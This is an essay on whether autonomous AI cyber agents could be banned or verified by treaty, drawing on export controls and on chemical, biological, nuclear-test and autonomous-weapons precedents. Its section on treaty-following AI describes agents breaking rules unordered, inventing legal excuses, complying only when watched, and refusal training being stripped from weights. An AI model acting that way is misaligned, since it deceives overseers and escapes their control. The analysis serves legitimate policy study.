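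BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, explains that the two exemptions depend on "the end use and the end user". A broader exception for cybersecurity exports does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

A rule about purpose can work for exports, because an official can ask who the buyer is and refuse a licence. A ban on possession involves no buyer, and every government would claim a good purpose for its own agents. The comparison is imperfect, since the Wassenaar negotiators were trying to separate defenders from attackers, not spies from saboteurs. But the Wassenaar list of military goods suggests they might have treated spies and saboteurs alike. Its entry on software for military offensive cyber operations includes both programs that destroy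 or disrupt systems and programs for reconnaissance.

Autonomous agents would also escape these controls. According to BIS, a tester who runs software on a US server against a client abroad has not exported it, so an agent that worked from a US data centre might never need a licence. The rules also exempt published software. It would be hard to argue that a general-purpose model was "specially designed" to command intrusion software when most people use it for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

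### Security testers and Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, but their work is legal because the companies that hire them consent to the break-ins. A rule based on consent would not separate spies from saboteurs, since neither has the owner's permission.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product first released in 2012, shows how little a tool's design can control its use. It lets security testers imitate a skilled attacker by installing an implant called Beacon, which takes commands and can move through a network. Criminals obtained cracked copies and used them to prepare ransomware attacks. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds breach used Beacon too.

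Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, checks its customers, but those checks did nothing about copies already in circulation. In April 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and a health industry group obtained a US court order against the servers behind cracked copies, which Microsoft linked to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 police in several countries identified 690 internet addresses associated with criminal use and took down 593. To the extent that these efforts worked, they did so by pursuing particular users, and they left the lawful product alone.

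Spying tools may be harder to separate from weapons when they are AI agents. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that older testing tools took predictable actions, had limited effects and required skilled users, while agents are less predictable, can have wider effects and require less skill. They describe a 2026 ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, and someone's use of an open-source hacking agent against Thailand's finance ministry.

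Requiring human approval wouldn't separate honest users from malicious ones. Happe and his colleagues point out that approval keeps an honest tester from causing accidental harm, but a criminal will approve the attack. A government that wants to cut off another country's electricity would approve it too.

### Features that a definition could use

One software feature that spies and testers rarely need is a destructive payload, such as the code that wiped Saudi Aramco's computers. A treaty could describe conventional programs of this kind fairly well, with an exception for hackers who delete records to hide their tracks. But an agent that can run commands on a computer can already delete files, because every operating system includes a command for it. A ban on destructive payloads would therefore miss a government that ordered an agent to delete files instead of writing a payload.

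Code for operating industrial equipment looks more promising. In December 2016 hackers cut off part of Kyiv's electricity with Industroyer, a program that could send commands to substation equipment in the equipment's own protocols. A spy would probably have no need to open a circuit breaker. Testers might, however, and since 2023 the American research organisation MITRE has offered free software that sends commands to industrial equipment so that utilities can practise defending it. An autonomous agent could also do without special code, as human attackers have. A year before the Kyiv attack, hackers took over Ukrainian grid operators' computers and opened the breakers with the operators' own software, leaving about 225,000 customers without power.

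A definition based on place would work better. A rule could forbid entering the systems that control a power grid, whatever the intruder meant to do there. The victim would have to prove only that the other state's hackers had got in, which is hard enough. Spies would lose live readings from those systems but could still copy documents from the office network. Volt Typhoon would have broken this rule in at least one case. At the water utility, where the hackers reached a server beside the control equipment, the two governments would probably have argued about where the control system began.

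This would restrict use. Helene Pleil and her colleagues in Germany, who study arms control for dual-use technology, also concluded that states should ban certain actions and not the tools, after reviewing the literature and interviewing experts, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*. The Pall Mall Process also focuses on how governments use and trade commercial spyware, without trying to outlaw it altogether.

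The ability to spread by itself is the software feature most likely to work in a rule defining cyber weapons. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid NotPetya, a self-spreading program that made computers unusable, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world within hours and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. Analysts could see from the code that it copied itself without anyone's approval.

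The definition would need adjusting for autonomous agents, because an agent that moves between machines without human approval is already spreading itself. The sensible boundary is the edge of the network its operators chose. A rule could forbid agents that can enter further networks unless a person has approved each one. This would barely restrict testers, who already work from a written list of systems the client has agreed to. It would restrict most spies only a little, and would protect them from the kind of spread that led to Stuxnet's discovery.

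A ban on self-spreading software would not separate spying tools from weapons. It would allow an agent that stayed inside one electricity company and blacked out a city, but might prohibit a spying program that spread on USB sticks. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into classified American military networks that way and tried to send information out. Spies sometimes need code that spreads beyond their control to reach isolated networks, so the ban would put some of their hardest targets out of reach.

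## Could anyone check that a ban was being kept?

A government that gave up its autonomous agents would want to know that its rivals had done the same. Nobody has a reliable way to check, and two theories of arms control help to explain why. A rule that only forbade certain attacks would be easier to check, because victims usually notice when an attack cuts off their power.

### Inspections give away secrets

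Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, though a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect anything at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse such inspections because inspectors learn too much. For example, inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

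An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War it had to prove to UN inspectors that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security, such as his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

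States can avoid this problem when they can check compliance from outside. In 1922 and 1930 the main naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. The same powers failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had fallen.

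Careful design can also make inspections less intrusive. In the early 1980s the US proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty relied instead on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

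### Weapons that look like ordinary software

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make inspection hardest. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so they compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the two versions apart and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely, which exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

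| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with few obstacles | Warships: treaties that relied on spying |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

They call the combination of look-alike versions and many uses a "dead zone". The US and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that close inspection of American spacecraft could expose sensitive information.

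The evidence for the dead zone is fairly thin. Only five of the study's 24 technologies fall in it, one of which is the motor vehicle, and Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies knowing which ones already had treaties. Technologies can also change category. Soviet rockets for warheads and for spacecraft used similar launch pads until the late 1960s, when the military began moving its missiles into silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, though both probably helped.

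A ban on autonomous cyber weapons would be hard to verify. Security testers use agents that behave much like an army's, and the strongest hacking models are general-purpose models that companies also use to write software, so a thorough inspection would have to cover much of the AI industry. The chemical weapons inspection system also covers a large civilian industry, but armies use chemical weapons for very little, so its inspectors learn less about the rest of an army's forces than AI inspectors would.

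### What inspectors would have to see

Suppose a treaty let Chinese inspectors check that the US National Security Agency had no autonomous agents. The inspectors would have to search computers that also held the agency's implants, stolen passwords and lists of targets. China could use what they learned to drive American spies out of its networks, even if they found no autonomous agents. The US would refuse such inspections, and so would China.

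The inspectors would also spoil any exploits they saw, because their government could get the flaws fixed. Agents may reduce this problem slightly, since a government whose agents find new flaws on demand has fewer old ones to protect. The main secret would then be the model itself, which an inspector could use as a weapon if they managed to copy it.

Copying also makes disarmament hard to prove. A state could delete its agents in front of foreign witnesses and keep a copy on a hidden drive. With enough computers, it could be running thousands of agents again within hours, whereas a navy that cheated needed years to finish a battleship. Outsiders can also obtain copies. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, and within about a month other hackers had built one of them into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.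 According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, someone who obtained only an agent's model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could rebuild the rest of the agent.

Cheating with cyber agents would also be easier to hide than Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model assumes. In the model, a state that builds a banned weapon reveals it, because rivals make concessions only to strength they know about. A secret programme can therefore be exposed by succeeding or by being caught. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding in a given period, and spies catch one in ten of the programmes that have not succeeded, the chance of exposure is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%. But a state with a banned hacking agent would gain by keeping it secret, since a warned target would start looking for it. If only spies could expose the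 programme, the chance would fall to about 10%.

### When would a ban be worth it?

An invented model shows how checking a ban interacts with the legitimate-purpose argument. Let *B* be the value to a state of its rivals giving up their agents, and *r* the share of that value it expects to get, allowing for cheating. *V* is the value of the state's own operations that it would have to give up, and *I* is the cost of inspection, including the secrets that inspectors would learn. The state gains from a ban only if

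*r* × *B* > *V* + *I*

The numbers below are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Rule | *B* | *V* | *I* | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright prohibition | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Outright prohibition, for a state that does little hacking | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Ban on unsupervised agents only | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ban on attacking infrastructure | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The legitimate-purpose argument is a claim that *V* is large. A state that values its agents at 6 will sign an outright prohibition only if it expects to get 80% of the benefit of its rivals' restraint, which is a lot to expect when nobody can inspect an intelligence agency. A state that does little hacking needs to expect only 30%. This may partly explain why the African Union takes a stricter view of cyber espionage than Britain does. Unfortunately, the states that would give up the most are also the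 ones whose agents other states would most like to ban.

*V* measures how useful the operations are, not how legitimate they are. North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the state, and their government would presumably be as reluctant to give that up as Britain would be to stop watching Russian submarines. *V* also covers only the value that autonomous agents add, not the whole value of a government's spying.

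Narrowing a ban makes a state more willing to sign only if it reduces the state's losses by a larger proportion than its gains. A ban on unsupervised agents alone would let the state's spies keep most of their tools, but its rivals would keep most of theirs too, so in this example the state is no more willing to sign. A ban on attacking infrastructure is more attractive because it removes much of what governments fear while losing them little intelligence.

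Stricter inspection does not necessarily make an outright ban worthwhile. Suppose that without inspectors a state expects to get 30% of a ban's benefit, which is worth 3, and gives up 6. With very intrusive inspectors it might expect 90%, worth 9, but it might also lose secrets worth 5, so it would give up 11. In both cases it gives up more than it gains. This illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Better technology for checking would help only if it raised the share of the benefit a state expects (*r*) without raising its losses from inspection (*I*) as much.

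### Spying to check a treaty

Governments have often relied on intelligence instead of inspections. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. Both allowed each side to check on the other with its "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase that covered satellites, radar and listening stations. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide what the other was looking for. The US did not publicly admit that it had photographic satellites until 1978. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies that states have limited without inspectors, relying on their own intelligence.

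To learn whether a rival was secretly building autonomous cyber agents, a government would probably try to hack the laboratory, and a ban would take away some of its best tools for doing so. The government would still have human hackers, informants and satellites. But if losing agents made spies worse at catching cheats, it would lower *r* as well as raising *V*.

A treaty could try to protect spying by computer as the 1972 agreements protected spying by satellite, but hackers who get into a laboratory's computers could also damage the laboratory, while a photographic satellite can only take pictures. The 1972 agreements also required each side to use methods consistent with international law. Satellites met that requirement, but U-2 flights did not. In the African Union's view, entering a foreign network without permission is also unlawful.

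A promise not to hide cyber agents would be even stranger. In the 1979 SALT II treaty, which the US never ratified, the US and the Soviet Union promised not to encrypt the radio signals from missile tests if that would stop the other side from checking the limits. The equivalent for cyber agents would be a promise to leave AI laboratories open to foreign hackers, and the same weak security would let criminals steal the agents.

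If a government's spies do catch a rival cheating, the government has to decide whether to publish the evidence. Publishing it may let the rival work out how the spies got it and cut off the source, but if the government keeps it secret, other governments have only its word that the rival cheated.

### Developers' usage records

The companies that run AI models can see what hackers ask those models to do, which no inspector has ever been able to see and victims of a break-in usually have to guess. Anthropic, for instance, based its account of the 2025 Chinese campaign on its own usage records. Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier reported that state-backed hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea used language models to go through stolen mailboxes and translate documents.

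A state can keep its activity out of a developer's records by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be a few months behind the best available. The developer's own government may not need to hide its use. If the National Security Agency uses an Anthropic model for offensive operations, Anthropic is unlikely to publish the records.

Records from American companies would therefore expose China's agents much more often than America's. China already accuses American companies of inventing evidence about Volt Typhoon and would be very unlikely to accept their records as evidence under a treaty. An international body could hold the records instead, but it would have to read the private requests of ordinary customers, and governments would want their own requests left out. The records are still worth having as evidence against hackers who use commercial models, even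 if no treaty could depend on them.

### Tracking computing power

AI models need specialised chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so states might track the chips instead of the software. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the US could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Rivals would have to be confident that the AI systems they knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest suggest that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the US.

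Monitoring computing power could work reasonably well for the huge data centres that companies use to train new models, but it would work badly for hacking agents, which need far less. The quickest run through the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network cost a little over $9 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 agents could work day and night for a year for about $83 million. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a large intelligence agency could probably hide that much computing among its ordinary use.

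A government would also rarely need to train a hacking model from scratch, because it could adapt a general-purpose model that someone had trained openly. Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would not know whether a particular data centre was serving office workers or breaking into a foreign ministry. Tracking chips would therefore miss any state with a modest number of them and a plausible civilian use.

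### Identifying the attacker

Investigators can already attribute many cyber operations to a government, though it may take months or years. Better attribution would do little to verify a ban on possessing agents, because an unused agent leaves no traces in anyone's network, but it would help much more with a ban on attacking infrastructure. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour when they can't limit a technology, though they acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage.

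If the rule applied only to AI agents, investigators would also have to show that an agent had carried out the attack. Speed is one clue, but an operator could slow an agent down until it looked human. A treaty could avoid this difficulty by forbidding the attack no matter what tool the attackers used.

States could still evade the rule by hiring criminals or working through hijacked devices, as Volt Typhoon did. They could also gain access to a power grid and wait, since a rule against attacks is not broken until an attack happens. But in the invented model, a state will accept such a rule if it expects as little as a third of the benefit, so attribution that failed quite often might still be good enough.

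### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A different approach is to build the rules into the agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states use agents that follow orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before each task or step, the agent would look for clauses that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the risk of breaking one. It would refuse if that risk was above an agreed limit. Because an agent can read a very long text quickly, the treaty could be much more detailed than usual, even listing particular undersea cables or data centres.

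One attraction of treaty-following agents is that they would replace a safeguard that states lose when they stop using people. A human hacker may refuse an illegal order, worry about prosecution or tell a journalist. An agent that was simply loyal to its government would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit, and other states couldn't know that nobody had ordered it. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would also need less intrusive inspection, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

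They think today's agents are still too unreliable for this. AI models are getting better at legal work, and in 2025 AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law competition received average to superior marks, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. The larger concern is that an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. An agent might invent a legal excuse for doing what its government wanted, or comply with the treaty only when it thought someone was watching.

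Even agents designed to follow a treaty perfectly would not stop a government that meant to cheat. It could show those agents to inspectors and give the forbidden work to another department's agents, or change the agents after the inspection. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, and a government would hold the weights of its own agents. They discuss special hardware that might enforce limits on what AI systems can do, but this hardware could take several years to develop, and a country that made its own chips could leave it out.

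Inspectors would therefore still have to confirm which agents a government was actually using, and most of the original problem would remain. The proposal would be most useful to a government that intended to keep its promises but feared that its agents might break them.

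## Have other bans coped with legitimate uses of the banned thing?

Governments sometimes sign bans that nobody can check, as they did in 1972 when they banned biological weapons without any inspectors. They also ban things that have legitimate uses, sometimes by exempting those uses and sometimes by giving them up. Such bans affect chlorine, which makes water safe to drink and in 1915 became the first lethal gas that an army used on a large scale; dangerous microbes, which drug companies grow to make vaccines; and nuclear explosions, which US and Soviet engineers once tried to use to move earth.

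Legitimate uses therefore don't necessarily prevent a ban. Autonomous cyber agents might still be harder to ban if an exemption for spying would allow most of what the ban was meant to stop, and states value that spying too much to give it up.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars its 193 members from developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. The chemical industry still operates much as it did before the ban.

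This works because the definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, and it covers even chemicals invented after diplomats wrote it.

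A rule based only on purpose would be as hard to enforce as the US–China pledge on commercial theft. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection.
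- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in moderate amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200.

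The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals determine only what members must report and where inspectors go. Chlorine is on none of the lists because too many businesses use it, but a government that uses it as a weapon still breaks the convention.

Even Schedule 1 leaves room for legitimate uses. It lists a nitrogen mustard that doctors use against some cancers, and saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish. Laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin for diagnostic tests, so in 1999 the members dropped the usual 30 days' notice for shipments of up to five milligrams.

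Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague compare a plastics factory's records with its storage tanks and pipework to see whether the phosgene is going where the company says. They can run their analysis equipment in a mode that reveals only listed chemicals, so the company keeps its recipes secret. American chemical companies helped design these inspections and supported the convention, which shows that the trade-off between checking and secrecy is sometimes manageable. The inspectors visit about 240 of nearly 5,000 industrial sites a year, or each site about once in 20 years on average, though they go to riskier sites more often. Any member may also demand a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory, but no member is known to have done so.

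Governments that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up a use of chemical weapons that many had regarded as legitimate, which was retaliation in kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, and many countries reserved the right to retaliate with them. The US kept about 28,000 tonnes for that purpose and the Soviet Union about 40,000. As late as 1989 the US wanted to keep 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the convention, but President George H. W. Bush dropped this demand in May 1991. The ban was easier to accept because gas masks and protective suits reduce the effect of chemical weapons, the wind can blow gas back on the army that released it, and both countries kept their nuclear weapons. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

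Some members have broken the rule anyway. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. The OPCW later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild punishment.

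In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Novichoks weren't on any of the lists at the time, but the attack was still illegal under the general rule. In 2019 the members added Novichoks to Schedule 1.

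The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemptions have caused trouble too. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, a purpose the treaty permits. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such drugs in the air does not count as law enforcement.

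A similar rule for autonomous agents would ban all of them except those for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Limits on quantity are useful for chemicals, because a government with 500 tonnes of sarin has no innocent explanation. They would be of little use for agents, which an operator can easily copy and delete. No type of agent is as obviously a weapon as sarin, either. The chemical exemption also protects farmers and drug companies, who never wanted nerve gas, whereas an exemption for spying would protect the same agencies that carry out sabotage.

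### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, make or keep microbes and toxins in types and quantities that protective or peaceful purposes don't justify. It has no lists of microbes and no inspectors. Members can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The US had already decided to give up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and scientists warned that they might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The scientists' warning applies quite well to autonomous cyber agents, which could help weaker states and criminals attack rich countries full of badly protected computers. The advisers' reasoning applies much less well, because American agencies do see a use for these agents.

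The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, built a huge secret biological weapons programme during the 1970s. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. This was good cover because Biopreparat did make some medicines, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The US suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that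 he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a system of inspections. The US rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research. That September the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how it would spread them. American officials considered this defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. Research on how hostile cyber agents behave would raise the same dispute, because building such an agent is the best way to study it.

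The US lost little by keeping to the Biological Weapons Convention while the Soviet Union broke it, because the US did not think it needed biological weapons. A government that gave up autonomous cyber agents while a rival secretly kept them would forgo intelligence for as long as it complied. An exemption that nobody can check is therefore tolerable only when the side that obeys the ban loses little by doing so.

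### Nuclear explosions for civil engineering

The same cyber agent can be used for espionage or sabotage. Nuclear explosives could likewise be used for mining or weapons development, and in that case governments did not keep an exemption for mining.

The American programme, Project Plowshare, carried out 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. One of them, in the Nevada desert in 1962, moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater nearly 400 metres across. American planners considered using the method to dig a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Its engineers used them to make a reservoir, put out burning gas wells, create underground storage and send shock waves through the ground to look for minerals.

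The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed the nuclear powers to sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions with countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But a nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and its designers learn something from each explosion that helps with the next. In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

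The US and the Soviet Union first tried regulation. In 1974 they agreed to limit nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Either side could have evaded this by testing a larger weapon and calling it excavation, so a second treaty in 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions. Neither side had to tell a peaceful explosion from a military one, because the same limit applied to both. A group of peaceful explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could measure each one separately. If the total exceeded 150 kilotons, the other side could also send observers with instruments. Neither treaty came into force until 1990, though both governments said they would respect the limit until then.

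A ban on all nuclear weapons tests could not use this solution, because even a small peaceful explosion might be a weapons test. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to suspend peaceful explosions in 1977 to help talks on a full ban, but the talks failed. When negotiations resumed in the 1990s, China defended peaceful explosions until June 1996. It then accepted a ban on them in return for a clause that lets members reconsider the subject ten years after the treaty comes into force, if none of them objects. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature that September, forbids all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

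States gave up peaceful nuclear explosions mainly because they had turned out to be a poor way to do the jobs proposed for them. The natural gas that American explosions released was radioactive, and people didn't want it in their homes. Digging a canal with nuclear explosions would have sent fallout across borders, which an earlier treaty forbade. Ordinary explosives and better drilling could do most of the same jobs. China seems to have raised the last serious objection to banning them.

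The test ban is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them are missing, including the US, China and India, which never ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, in the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and no country has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since 1988.

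The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a ban on cyber agents that makes no exception for spying. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the test ban's monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though its yield was under a kiloton. Nobody has a comparable way to detect spying, which depends on going unnoticed.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Ee and colleagues rely more on autonomous weapons than on any other precedent. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that bans or restricts particular weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules, and by December 2025 it had provisionally agreed on a definition (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

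The members hoped to start treaty negotiations at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks on binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

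The opposition was clear before the conference. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that the US, supported by Russia, India and Turkey, preferred something closer to guidelines and had formally lobbied at least six countries. Later that month, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed a *Washington Post* report that the US and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected.

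Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night in November. At the start of the week, a majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same result.

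On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators called this better than nothing. The agreement goes slightly further than the experts' previous mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the decision was "pushing the can down the road" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

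According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, some governments that oppose a ban argue that autonomous weapons could work where an enemy has cut communications, attack in large swarms, and hit military targets more accurately with less risk to civilians. Supporters of a ban reply that terrorists could use such swarms as a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

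The claim that such technology could protect civilians can sound stronger than it is. U.S. Mission Geneva's *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists five ways it could do so, including munitions that destroy or disable themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and better predictions of an attack's effects. None of these three requires a weapon that picks its own targets. Only one of the five, automating target selection and engagement, clearly conflicts with a rule that a person must make those decisions.

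Russia makes much the same case. Its Foreign Ministry says suitable weapons can be much more effective than human operators and less prone to error. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia also considers existing law and its own weapons reviews sufficient. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Russia came very close to the legitimate-purpose argument when it referred to states' "legitimate defense interests" in these weapons.

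The November result supports the prediction that Ee and colleagues made in March. Russia and the US would not commit even to negotiating limits, a much smaller step than an outright prohibition. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

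The talks are weaker evidence that legitimate uses caused the refusal. Russia also raised procedural objections, and a government that dislikes binding rules will find a respectable reason to oppose any of them. The consensus rule also contributed a lot to the failure. In the 1990s, talks under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, so Canada and others negotiated a ban outside it, which opened for signature in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the US, Russia and China stayed out. Landmines also had a legitimate use in defending borders, which became urgent again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A similar ban on autonomous cyber agents could attract many members, but it would probably miss the states with the best hackers and might lose others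 in a crisis.

Opponents of a weapons treaty can also argue that the law of armed conflict already governs how armies choose targets. Defenders of cyber espionage cannot make this argument, because that law rarely applies to spying.

### Where cyber espionage fits

The table treats chemicals, microbes and nuclear explosives by their legitimate uses, because those are what an overbroad ban would have cost.

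| Case | Legitimate use | Value to major powers | Could outsiders tell it apart? | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Industry, farming, medicine | Very high | Mostly, by type and quantity | Few, but the use stayed legal | Ban with exemptions and inspectors; Syria broke it |
| Biological weapons | Vaccines, medicine, defensive research | Very high | Often not | Few, but the use stayed legal | Ban with exemptions and no inspectors; the Soviet Union cheated |
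| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Excavation, gas extraction | Low by 1996 | No | Ordinary explosives, drilling | Prohibited along with weapons tests; treaty not in force |
| Autonomous weapons | Accurate strikes, fighting without communications | High | Rarely, since one weapon can serve many uses | Remote control, unless the enemy jams it | No treaty; talks continue until 2028 |
| Autonomous agents for cyber espionage | Intelligence on rivals | High | Not from the software | Human hackers and supervised agents, for most targets | No treaty |

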